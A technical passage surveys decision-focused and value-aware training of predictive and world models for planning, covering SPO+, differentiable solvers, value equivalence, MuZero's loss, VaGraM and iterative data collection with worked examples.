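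$$\mathbb{E}[w^*(c)]=\mathbb{E}[w^*(2\hat c-c)].$$

If *c* is symmetric about its mean, then $2\bar c-c$ has the same distribution as *c*, so predicting $\hat c=\bar c$ solves the equation. The other conditions ensure that this is the only solution and that the mean leads to the best decision.

An invented example shows why symmetry matters. Suppose Route A is 1 minute faster than Route B on 80% of days but 10 minutes slower on the other 20%, and the features can't be used to distinguish those days. Route B is faster by 1.2 minutes on average. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that Route A is faster by half a minute, so the planner takes Route A and loses an average of 1.2 minutes a day. Adding a little noise to each outcome, so that the density is positive everywhere, doesn't fix this. Delays on real roads are often skewed like this.

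Least squares gets this case right because it predicts the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that least squares is consistent as well, so consistency is no reason to prefer SPO+. The argument for SPO+ has to rest on cases where the model cannot represent the true average costs.

### The shortest-path experiment

To test such models, Elmachtoub and Grigas simulated the road grid that Hu and colleagues later used. Travel times followed a polynomial of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The models trained with SPO+, least squares and absolute error were all linear, so a higher degree made them more misspecified. They also trained random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. They used 100, 1,000 or 5,000 training examples, with and without noise. They repeated each setting 50 times and measured regret on 10,000 new examples.

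At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear models did about equally well, with least squares slightly better when the data were noisy. As the degree rose, SPO+ generally became the best. Random forests were almost always the worst with 100 or 1,000 examples, but they did as well as SPO+ when trained on 5,000.

Some of the gap between SPO+ and least squares at high degrees comes from least squares' sensitivity to outliers. A high-degree polynomial produces a few extremely long travel times, and squaring the errors makes those cases count heavily. With 1,000 examples at degrees 6 and 8, random forests beat least squares but only matched training on absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers. SPO+ still clearly beat all three, so outliers do not explain its whole advantage.

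A second experiment, in which the program chose a portfolio from 50 assets, showed a similar pattern, but the relationship had to be more strongly curved before SPO+ did better. The results are consistent with the theorems of Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, in which plain estimation has the advantage when the model class is correct.

### Differentiating through the solver

SPO+ avoids the derivative of the decision. If the best decision moves smoothly as the predictions change, that derivative is informative, and one can compute it without a formula for the decision itself. At an unconstrained minimum of a smooth cost *f*(ĉ, *w*), the slope in *w* is zero. It has to remain zero when ĉ changes, and differentiating this condition gives

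$$\frac{dw^*}{d\hat c}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial \hat c}.$$

For a constrained problem, applying the same step to the optimality conditions (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions) gives a system of linear equations for the derivative.

*Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017) applied this approach to decisions under uncertainty, where the model predicts a distribution. For example, the model predicts the mean and variance of electricity demand, and the solver schedules generators to keep the expected cost low. Training through the solver improved performance by 38.6% over a highly optimized real-world scheduling algorithm. In experiments the paper describes as preliminary, it also substantially outperformed maximum likelihood training, except in the rare case where the likelihood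 model described the distribution perfectly.

Linear problems need smoothing before this works. A common method adds μ‖*w*‖² to the predicted cost during training, which makes the solver spread its choice over several options when their predicted costs are close. With two routes, the share of traffic on Route A becomes ½ + (predicted gap)/(4μ), cut off at 0 and 1. For the prediction (11.2, 10.9) and μ = 1, the solver sends 42.5% of traffic along Route A. The regret of 0.575 falls as the predicted gap rises, so gradient descent can improve the model. But with μ = 0.1, all traffic goes along Route B and the gradient is zero again. Strong smoothing can also worsen decisions, since with μ = 1 even perfect predictions would leave a quarter of the traffic on the slower route.

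Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, found the same problem in larger cases. They simulated choosing the most valuable of up to 100 items, with predicted values at least 1 apart. The gradient of the regret was zero at every smoothing strength below 1. Above 1, the smoothed solution moved away from the true one. Engineers usually keep the smoothing weak to avoid distorting the problem, which leaves much of the gradient at zero. Even where the gradient is nonzero, it has no component along errors that leave the decision unchanged.

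### Perturbation and learned losses

Adding random noise to the predictions also smooths the decision. The program solves the problem many times with different noise and averages the solutions. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on each cost, the prediction (11.2, 10.9) leads to Route A about 42% of the time, and this share changes smoothly with the prediction. Less noise keeps the smoothed problem closer to the real one but makes the estimated gradient more erratic.

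A variant that takes less computation solves the problem only once more, after adding a multiple δ of the true costs to the predicted ones. With δ = 0.5, the costs (11.2, 10.9) become (16.2, 16.4) and the solver switches to Route A. The difference between the two solutions, (1, −1), serves as the gradient. With δ = 0.2, the solver would stay on Route B and the difference would be zero, so δ needs tuning. These methods can use any solver, because they need only the decision it returns.

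In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) take the solver out of the training loop. For each training example, they first sample predictions close to the true values, run the solver on each and record how good the resulting decision is. They then fit a simple convex function to these results and use it as the model's training loss. The simplest version is a weighted squared error, with larger weights on the values that matter more to the decision. Other versions weight overprediction and underprediction differently, or add terms for errors that occur together.

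They tested these losses on three problems, scoring random predictions as 0 and perfect ones as 1.

| Training loss | Picking the best of 50 resources | Choosing websites for adverts | Stock portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.95 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Decision-focused, differentiating through the solver | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Learned weighted squared error | −0.93 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| The same, separate weights for over- and underprediction | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
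| Learned quadratic | −0.75 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| The same, separate weights for over- and underprediction | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

The form of the loss mattered a great deal. In the resource problem, a linear model had to approximate a cubic relationship. Overestimating the value of the best resource does no harm there, but underestimating it can lead to a worse choice, and only the learned losses that treated the two errors differently did well. In the advertising problem, the best choice depends on the sum of predicted click rates over many users, so errors in the same direction add up. The quadratic losses did best because they penalize such combinations. The portfolio problem is already smooth, and differentiating through the solver did best by a small margin.

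Shah and colleagues also checked how accurately the learned losses reproduced the true decision loss. Accuracy on the predictions the trained model made was closely correlated with the quality of the final decisions, but accuracy on the sampled predictions near the truth was a poor indicator of it. A learned loss is itself a model fitted on one set of points and used on another, so it can fail for the same reason as the cart's model in the first section.

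*Decision-Focused Learning: When and Why Traditional Prediction Models Fail* (2026) describes later versions that share information between examples by computing the parameters of the loss from the features, as well as methods that predict the decision directly, without an optimizer. These perform well in practice, but their guarantees depend heavily on how closely the training loss matches the decision loss.

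### Which method wins where

A survey by Mandi and colleagues compared ten decision-focused methods with plain prediction on seven problems. Besides SPO+, smoothed solvers and perturbation, it included losses that compare decisions from a stored list. A contrastive loss trains the model to give the truly best decision a lower predicted cost than the others on the list. A ranking loss trains it to rank the listed decisions correctly. Both save time because the list replaces most calls to the solver.

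| Problem | Methods with the lowest regret | Plain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grid routes, degree 1 | Plain prediction, then SPO+ | Best |
| Grid routes, degree 8 | A perturbation method | Worse than all but one other method |
| Portfolio | SPO+, contrastive and ranking losses | Close behind; ahead of smoothing and perturbation |
| Routes across map images | Ranking losses and SPO+ | Far worse than every other method |
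| Scheduling jobs by energy price | SPO+, perturbation, contrastive and one ranking loss | Ahead of two ranking losses |
| Knapsack (most valuable load within a weight limit) | A smoothed solver or a perturbation method, depending on the limit | Behind both, and behind SPO+ |
| Matching papers that cite each other | Smoothed solvers and a perturbation method | Regret very high, as for every method |

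In the remaining problem, selecting a subset of items, the data included only the correct selections, not the values behind them. SPO+ needs those values, so it was left out of the comparison. Most of the other methods did about equally well.

No method performed best on every problem. SPO+ was the most dependable and did well on most problems, even when another method beat it. Smoothed solvers did well when allowing fractional decisions hardly changed the solution, as in the knapsack problem, but poorly in scheduling, where it probably changed the solution a great deal.

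Most of these tests used a linear model, partly to see how the methods cope with imperfect predictions, and this puts plain prediction at a disadvantage. In the map problem, though, the model was a convolutional neural network that predicted the cost of each square from an image, and plain prediction still did far worse than the other methods. Its disadvantage grew with the size of the map, because the same level of error has more chances to change the decision on a longer route. Results from real applications are more mixed. The survey describes a delivery-routing project in which decision-focused learning brought no advantage, which the researchers attributed to having fewer than 200 training examples.

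Training for decisions also takes more computation. In the scheduling problem, a pass through the data took almost 100 times as long with SPO+ or perturbation as with plain prediction. The contrastive and ranking losses ran the solver for only 5% of examples and were much faster.

In experiments from 2025, Mandi and colleagues looked for a method that is both quick and reliable. They compared training on regret itself, through a smoothed solver, with training on SPO+ or a contrastive loss through the same solver. The tasks were shortest paths, knapsack problems and warehouse placement, all with linear models of a curved relationship. Training on either substitute led to lower regret than training on regret directly, because the substitutes' gradients contain a term for the difference between the best decision and the solver's decision, and this term doesn't vanish when the smoothing has no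 effect.

When the solver is not smoothed, the gradient of the contrastive loss becomes zero as soon as the model ranks the right option first, by any margin. If two items are worth 5 and 10 and the model predicts 8 and 8.01, it gets no further correction, and a small error on new data can reverse the choice. SPO+ would keep correcting the model until the predicted difference reached 2.5. Smoothing fixes this by keeping a gradient near the tie, and the contrastive loss then gave the lowest regret in this part of the study.

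Mandi and colleagues combined the contrastive loss with DYS-Net, a fast approximate solver built from neural-network operations. On larger problems, the combination had the lowest regret and the shortest training time of the decision-focused methods tested on warehouse placement. On shortest paths, it had the second-lowest regret, behind SPO+, but trained in a third of the time. On knapsack problems, it was second to a perturbation method but nearly five times as fast. For problems of this kind, training time is therefore a weaker objection to decision-focused learning than it was in the survey.

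### Uncertain constraints and lists of plans

Nearly all of these methods assume that the solver knows exactly which decisions are possible. If the model also has to predict a constraint, such as how much weight a bridge can carry, an error may lead to an impossible plan. Regret alone is not enough in this case, and the survey describes a variant, post-hoc regret, that adds the cost of correcting the plan afterwards. Most of the methods also minimize average regret, which can be low even if a few decisions are disastrous. The survey lists training against bad cases as largely open work.

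A world model fits the one-shot form if its planner chooses from a fixed list of plans. The vector *w* then marks one plan, and ĉ holds the model's predicted total cost for each. SPO+ applies without change, but it needs the true cost of every plan on the list. A robot's log, like the cart driver's, usually can't provide these costs, but a simulator can, as it did when Lu and colleagues executed all of a planner's final candidates.

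## The case for models that reproduce values instead of states

A robot that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, far too many to evaluate one by one. Many reinforcement learning programs therefore use a value function to compare actions. If the planner already knows the rewards, the model affects a Bellman update only through the average value of the next state. Supporters of value-aware training fit the model to get this average right, and they accept any error about the next state that leaves the average unchanged.

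### A loss built on the value function

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called likelihood training "an overkill" because it ignores the structure of the decision problem. Their alternative, value-aware model learning (VAML), measures a model's error by its effect on values. For a value function *V*, true transition probabilities *M* and a model $\hat M$, the loss is

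$$\ell_V(\hat M)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(\hat s)]\Big)^2.$$

In the cart example, an intact load is worth 10 and a spill is worth 0, so the loss at each speed is 100 times the squared error in the spill risk.

Nobody knows *V* before planning, and planning requires the model. The 2017 method therefore chooses a set of functions that should contain *V* and minimizes the loss for the worst function in the set. By Pinsker's inequality, a model with a nearly perfect likelihood also has a small worst-case loss. The reverse need not hold, because if the set contains only constant functions, every model has a loss of zero, however badly it predicts the next state. A broad set rules out many of these inaccurate models. For example, if the set contains every function whose slope is at most 1, the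 worst-case loss is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the predicted outcomes into the true ones.

Finding the worst function is hard when the set consists of neural networks. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, avoids the search by looking at how value iteration works. That planning method starts with a rough value function and applies the Bellman update to it again and again. To compute round *k* + 1 correctly, the model needs the right average for only one function, the current estimate $V_k$. The iterative method (IterVAML) therefore fits the model to observed transitions by minimizing

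$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(V_k(s'_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)}[V_k(\hat s)]\Big)^2,$$

uses the fitted model to compute $V_{k+1}$, and repeats both steps.

Farahmand proved that, for a fixed value function, the squared error of the fitted model exceeds that of the best model in its class by a term that shrinks like $n^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for more complex classes. With unlimited data, the method therefore finds the model in the class with the lowest such error, even if the class doesn't contain the true model. Integrated training has the same advantage in one-shot problems.

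A second theorem bounds how much worse the final policy is than the best one. After *K* rounds, the average loss in value is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\bar C\,\max_{k<K}\big(\|\varepsilon_k\|+\gamma\|e_k\|\big)+2\gamma^K R_{\max}\Big],$$

where $e_k$ is the model's error in the average next value, $\varepsilon_k$ is the error in fitting the new value function, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest expected reward. The factor (1 − γ)² also appears in the original simulation lemma. But that lemma uses the model's largest error about the next state, while this bound uses its average error about values over the data. In exchange, the bound includes $\bar C$, which measures how much more often some policy could visit a situation than the data do. For a log like the cautious driver's, with no passes at speeds 4 and 5, $\bar C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Farahmand left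 experiments with the method to later work.

### Wet and dry roads

A value-aware loss can be zero even when a model predicts the wrong state probabilities. In an invented example, a car turns onto a road that is wet 90% of the time and dry the other 10%, and both conditions are worth 5 to a slow driver. A model with the odds swapped, so that it predicts a dry road 90% of the time, still gives the correct average next value of 5, so its value-aware loss is zero. Likelihood training would penalize it heavily. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents this flexibility as an advantage, since a model can be useful for finding a good policy without matching the observed states exactly.

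Suppose the planner then considers driving fast. A dry road is worth 8 to a fast driver, but a wet one is worth −20.

| Policy | Value if dry | Value if wet | True average | Average under the swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | 8 | −20 | −17.2 | 5.2 |

The model predicts a gain of 0.2 from driving fast, so the planner switches to it and loses 22.2. The earlier training did not penalize this model, because the slow driver's values don't depend on the weather.

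The iterative method can correct the model once it has the fast driver's values. The squared error of the swapped model is then 22.4², or about 502, and further training moves the predicted chance of a wet road towards 90%. But the planner uses the old model when it first decides whether to drive fast. A wrong decision does little harm in a simulator and provides useful data, but on a real road it could wreck the car.

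### Equivalence for a set of policies and functions

The swapped model is good enough for one driver and dangerous for another, so any claim that a model is adequate has to specify its use. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Write $\mathcal T_\pi v$ for the Bellman update of a function *v* under policy π in the real environment, and $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v$ for the same update computed with the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

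$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

Each policy in Π and each function in 𝒱 adds conditions that the model has to meet, so the set of acceptable models can only shrink as Π and 𝒱 grow. The true model meets every condition, so it always stays in the set if the engineers' model class contains it.

Adding a function doesn't always shrink the set of allowed models. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a model that gives correct updates for two functions also gives correct updates for any weighted combination of them. Constant functions also add no condition on the predicted odds, because probabilities always sum to one. The slow driver's values, 5 and 5, are constant, so they don't constrain the road model. The fast driver's values determine it, since 8*q* − 20(1 − *q*) equals −17.2 only if the chance *q*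 of a dry road is 10%. If the road could also be icy, one such function would still allow a line of wrong models, and excluding them would take a second independent function.

Grimm and colleagues counted the remaining freedom for problems with finitely many states and actions. With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, a table of transition probabilities has |*S*||*A*|(|*S*| − 1) free numbers. After the engineers impose *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, the dimension of the set of acceptable tables is at most

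$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big).$$

With 100 states and 4 actions, the table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free numbers. Matching values for 10 functions, under four policies that together take every action in every state, leaves at most 36,000 of them free. With 100 independent functions, none are free, and only the true table matches.

If the model class is misspecified, no model in it can be equivalent to the environment for every policy and function. The approach therefore works only if engineers require equivalence just for the policies and functions that matter to the planner. Likelihood training is not restricted in this way, and Grimm and colleagues proved that it can miss a value-equivalent model even when the class contains one. Suppose a very small model uses one number for both the chance that the car ahead brakes (actually 10%) and the chance that it is white (50%). Likelihood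 training sets the number to 30%. If only braking affects the value, the value-equivalent setting is 10%, and the wrong prediction about colour does no harm.

Knowing which value functions a planner can represent can help in choosing the functions. Some planners represent every value function as a weighted sum of fixed features. If a model gives correct updates for those features, it also gives correct updates for every value function the planner can represent. No such short list covers every function a neural network can represent, so Grimm and colleagues tried randomly generated networks, as well as the true value functions of random policies.

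"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" compares value-equivalent models with models trained by maximum likelihood on a maze of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and cartpole. Each model had restricted capacity and was trained on data gathered with random actions. The policy planned with the model was then tested in the real environment. Value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was tightly restricted. The results support the argument for value equivalence in small models, but the tasks were simple and random actions could cover them reasonably well.

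### Proper value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions. If a program applies a policy's Bellman update over and over, the result converges to that policy's value function, whatever function it started from. Requiring the model to agree with the environment in this limit gives a simpler condition. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

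$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi,$$

where $v_\pi$ is the policy's true value function and $\tilde v_\pi$ is its value function in the model.

This requirement is weaker than ordinary value equivalence over the same policies and all their value functions, because the model has to reproduce each policy's update only for that policy's own values. It doesn't have to give the right result when a planner applies the slow driver's policy to the fast driver's values.

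The set of acceptable models can therefore include models other than the true one, even when Π contains every policy. A model can predict anything for parts of the state that never affect any policy's value, such as the background of an image. Errors can also cancel. In a four-room maze, Grimm and colleagues found a model that allowed diagonal moves the real maze doesn't, yet every policy had the same value in the model as in the maze.

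A model that reproduces values instead of states can still be safe to plan with. Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model is proper value equivalent for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state), the best policy in the model is also best in reality. Such a model assigns each of these policies its true value, so it ranks them correctly, and some deterministic policy is always optimal.

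Leaving out even one policy can break the guarantee. The missing policy may be the best one, whose value the model underestimates, or a bad one whose value it overestimates, as with the fast driver. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰, so no training run can check them one by one.

### MuZero's loss

MuZero, a DeepMind program, plays Go, chess and Atari video games by planning with a learned model. It encodes an observation as a latent state $z_t^0$ and then predicts the latent states $z_t^1,\dots,z_t^K$ that follow from the next *K* recorded actions. At each step it also predicts a reward $\tilde r$ and a value *v*. Grimm and colleagues write a simplified form of its model loss as

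$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(V_{t+k}-v(z_t^k)\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\tilde r(z_t^k)\big)^2\Big].$$

The target $V_{t+k}$ is the discounted sum of the next *n* recorded rewards plus the estimated value of the state after them. The real program predicts a distribution over ranges of values and uses a cross-entropy loss. No term in the loss compares a latent state with an image, so the model can drop any detail that doesn't help predict rewards or values.

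Grimm and colleagues showed that this loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the squared error in proper value equivalence for the behaviour policy. Their argument starts from an inequality that holds for any estimate *v* of a policy's true value function:

$$\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^k v_\pi\|\;\le\;(\gamma^k+\gamma^n)\,\|v_\pi-v\|+\|\mathcal T_\pi^n v-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^k v\|.$$

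The double bars stand for the largest difference over all states. The left side is zero when the model reproduces the policy's values. The first term on the right is the error in the estimated value function. This error counts for less after more updates because each update shrinks a difference by a factor of γ. The second term compares an *n*-step update in the real environment with a *k*-step update in the model. MuZero's loss penalizes both kinds of error. The full proof also assumes that the value estimate has no very large errors in states that the policy rarely visits.

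The result covers only one policy, while the guarantee for planning requires all deterministic ones. A 2020 paper from the same group suggested that MuZero might roughly cover the policies and functions that planning needs, because it trains on many action sequences and predicts several quantities. The later proof doesn't establish this, and experiments would have to show how well MuZero's model estimates the value of unfamiliar policies.

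Grimm and colleagues found that adding policies helps. They stored MuZero's past policies with their estimated value functions and added a loss term for them. After 500 million frames on the standard set of 57 Atari games, the modified program had a slightly but significantly higher median score than the original. The published MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in the comparable setting, so the test covers only early learning. Grimm and colleagues also note that replaying old data may give some of the same benefit.

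### Predictions outside the reachable states

A neural network returns a value for any input, including states that no real system could reach, but training makes those values meaningful only near the recorded data. A value-aware loss compares only the values of the predicted and observed states, so a model can reduce it by predicting an impossible state whose value happens to match that of the observed state.

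Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to swing upright. They trained a policy and a value function without a model, saving the value function every 200 simulator steps. They then trained models on transitions from all over the state space, switching to the next saved value function every 1,000 training steps. This setup isolated the effect of the loss, because the models' errors could not affect the value functions.

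With a linear model, IterVAML's loss gave the smallest value error on new data. A neural network with only 16 hidden units, trained with the same loss, fitted the first value function but diverged soon after the value function changed. The network had learned to predict states the pendulum cannot reach. When the value function changed, the values of those states changed arbitrarily, and gradient descent could not bring the predictions back. Plain least squares remained stable because it always pulls the prediction towards the observed state.

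The repair, called VaGraM, uses the value function only at observed states. If the prediction *ŝ* is close to the observed next state *s′*, a first-order approximation gives

$$V(\hat s)\approx V(s')+\nabla V(s')^\top(\hat s-s').$$

Putting this into the value-aware loss leaves

$$\big(V(s')-V(\hat s)\big)^2\approx\big(\nabla V(s')^\top(\hat s-s')\big)^2.$$

The gradient ∇*V* measures how sharply the value changes with each part of the state. If the value rises by 3 per unit of angle and by 1 per unit of speed, then errors of $e_1$ in the angle and $e_2$ in the speed give a loss of (3$e_1$ + $e_2$)².

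This is still not enough. Errors of 1 and −3 cancel and give a loss of zero, but so do errors of 100 and −300, for which the approximation is worthless. Voelcker and colleagues therefore apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of *d* terms is at most *d* times the sum of their squares. In the example,

$$(3e_1+e_2)^2\le 2\,(9e_1^2+e_2^2).$$

The right side can be zero only if both errors are zero. For a state with *d* coordinates, dropping the constant factor *d* gives the VaGraM loss:

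$$\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s'_i)\right)^2\big(\hat s_{ij}-s'_{ij}\big)^2.$$

This loss is least squares with a separate weight for each coordinate of each observation. An error in the angle adds nine times as much to the loss as an equal error in the speed. The loss allows less freedom than value-aware training was meant to provide, since it penalizes errors of 1 in the angle and −3 in the speed even though their effects on the value cancel. But it keeps the prediction near the data unless some of the derivatives are zero.

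On the pendulum, VaGraM stayed stable with both a linear model and a neural network. Its value error was clearly smaller than that of least squares with the linear model, but the two methods reached roughly the same solution with the neural network, because the network could fit the pendulum's motion well enough that VaGraM's weighting no longer mattered. VaGraM's clearest gains came on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, when the network was small or the state included irrelevant inputs.

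Voelcker and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of adding a small amount of ordinary least-squares loss to the iterative value-aware loss. The method could then swing up the pendulum but still failed to balance cartpole.

VaGraM has a weakness of its own, because its weights depend on the slope of a learned function and that slope can be erratic. Even after Voelcker and colleagues capped the largest gradients, training was unstable on Ant, a four-legged simulated robot. Normalizing the networks fixed Ant but made results worse on half cheetah and on a walking robot. Without that normalization, VaGraM had done about as well as likelihood training on those two. (These are corrected results, which replace a set affected by a bug in the original code.)

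### Sampled losses and too little variance

A second fault appears when the model is stochastic, meaning it predicts a probability distribution over next states. Computing the average value of those states exactly is often impractical, so programs sample one state from the model and compare its value with that of the observed next state. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that this shortcut favours models with too little variance.

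Suppose an action leads with even odds to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A correct model samples the two states with the same odds, so its sample matches the real outcome half the time and is off by 10 the other half, and its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 is always off by 5, so its average squared error is 25.

The general formula explains the difference:

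$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat s)-V(s'))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat s)]-\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}[V(\hat s)]+\operatorname{Var}[V(s')].$$

The first term on the right is the error that the loss is meant to measure. The last is the randomness of the environment, which no model can change. The middle term penalizes the model for predicting any randomness in value, even when the prediction is right.

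Always predicting a state worth 5 doesn't change this Bellman update, because the average next value is still 5. The update goes wrong if no such state exists. Suppose the nearest available state is worth 4. Always predicting it gives a loss of 26, still far below 50, but lowers the average next value from 5 to 4.

Averaging *k* samples from the model divides the unwanted term by *k*. This reduces the bias without removing it, and in the example the correct model needs more than 25 samples to beat the one that always predicts 4. Voelcker and colleagues instead estimate the unwanted term and subtract it:

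$$\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^kV(\hat s_i)-V(s')\Big)^2-\frac1k\,\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}[V(\hat s)].$$

This takes as few as two samples. Learning value functions involves a similar, well-known problem, but there the variance comes from the real environment, and a program usually cannot repeat the same step to estimate it. Here the variance comes from the model, which the program can sample as many times as it needs.

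| Model | Average next value | Loss, one sample | Loss, four samples | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 at even odds (correct) | 5 | 50 | 31.25 | 25 |
| Always a state worth 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Always a state worth 4 | 4 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

The corrected loss ties the first two models, as it should, because both give the right Bellman update.

Most MuZero-style programs avoid the problem by using deterministic models, which have no variance to penalize. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a deterministic model can be enough for one-step predictions even in a random environment. If the states form a connected space and values change continuously over it, some state always has exactly the average value of the possible next states, and the model can predict that state. The proof shows only that a suitable model exists, so training may not find it, and the result doesn't extend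 to predictions many steps ahead.

MuZero's loss has a further problem with stochastic models because it also trains the value function. It moves the value of the state the model sampled towards a target computed from the state that occurred. Even a perfect model often samples a different state from the one that occurred. In the example, the states worth 0 and 10 each get a target of 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so training only on these targets moves both values to 5. The variance correction does not fully solve this, since it guarantees only the average. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model alone and training the value function in the usual way, on each state's own reward and successor.

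The correction was tested on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, each with 50 states and 10 possible successors per state. The models were too restricted to represent all the transition probabilities, and the task was to estimate the value of a fixed policy with known rewards. The correction made no difference where transitions were nearly deterministic. In the other problems, the corrected loss reliably gave a smaller value error than the uncorrected losses or likelihood training. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because the models started training with very random predictions.

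The correction's effect was less uniform in control. Voelcker and colleagues tested a program that learned a latent model and planned with it, using seven tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks. It made less difference on the dog tasks, and less for the IterVAML-style loss, which trains only the model. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because their randomness makes model errors harder to exploit. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with the IterVAML-style loss did best.

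That last result is surprising because the same kind of loss diverged in the pendulum experiment. Voelcker and colleagues found that it was stable in their latent model, which suggests that the earlier failure depended partly on the architecture. But on the humanoid tasks, training with this loss achieved very little until they added a second loss that trains the model to predict the encoding of the next state.

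## The case for changing the data or restraining the optimizer

No loss can correct an error that doesn't show up in the data, such as the cart model's error at speed 5. Some researchers therefore leave the loss mostly unchanged and collect or construct training data that cover the optimizer's choices. Others use the data they have and keep the optimizer from relying on predictions that the data don't support.

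### Training on the optimizer's own choices

Control engineers often work in rounds. They fit a model, test the resulting controller, and collect more data where it fails. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee:

1. Plan a policy in the current model.
2. Run it in the real system and record what happens.
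3. Add these transitions to the data, along with about as many from a fixed source of exploration data, such as an expert's runs.
4. Refit the model to everything collected so far, for example by likelihood, and return to step 1.

The re-weighting that Lambert and colleagues tried required knowing the best path in advance. Running the actions the planner chooses avoids this requirement, because the results show where the model has to be accurate.

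To see what the loop gains, compare it with fitting the model once to the exploration data. Let *J*(π) be the expected total cost of a policy, π̂ the policy the planner finds, and π′ any policy to compare it with. For a model fitted once, Ross and Bagnell proved that

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+\tfrac12\,(c^{\hat\pi}+c^{\pi'})\,H\,\varepsilon.$$

Here ε is the model's average prediction error on the exploration data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's shortfall within the model. *H* is γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of one-step costs. The factor $c^{\pi}$ is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the exploration data include it. For the loop, with π̂ now the best policy found in any round, the bound becomes

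$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\bar\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+c^{\pi'}H\,(\varepsilon_{\text{class}}+\varepsilon_N),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the error of the best model in the class on all the data the loop collects, and $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

The factor $c^{\hat\pi}$ has disappeared because half the data in the loop come from the planner's own policies, so a model that is badly wrong about them has a high training loss. This factor was the most harmful, because nobody knows π̂ in advance and planners tend to exploit the model where data are scarce. It is infinite for the cart's planned speed of 5. The factor $c^{\pi'}$ remains, so the exploration data must still cover what a good policy would do.

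Suppose each round adds 100 passes at the planned speed and 100 by the cautious driver. The first plan is speed 5, and about 90 loads fall off. Refitting the straight line raises its slope from 0.004 to about 0.125, and the planner switches to speed 1, which cuts the regret from 5.2 to 1.1. But the cautious driver's safe passes then lower the slope again. After a few more rounds it falls below 1/9, and the planner goes back to speed 5.

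The guarantee allows for this outcome, since Ross and Bagnell proved that either the loop finds a good policy or no model in the class has a low error on the collected data. The original log gave the engineers no warning, but they would notice the poor fit to the collected data and could switch to a model with a separate risk for each speed. If that model assumes no risk where it has no data, the loop tries speed 5, then speed 4, and settles on speed 3 or speed 2, having spilled about 130 loads by then.

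Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter, using linear models. In one hovering task, the controls took effect one step late, a delay the models could not represent. The loop learned to hover with each of three sources of exploration data, whereas fitting the models only once succeeded with just one source. The loop's final controllers also beat the expert that had supplied some of the data. An older version of the loop, which used expert data only in the first round, soon stopped improving.

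Letting agents gather their own data makes the model more accurate where decisions depend on it, which the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) still gives as a reason to do so. But the method requires running policies in the real system before they perform well.

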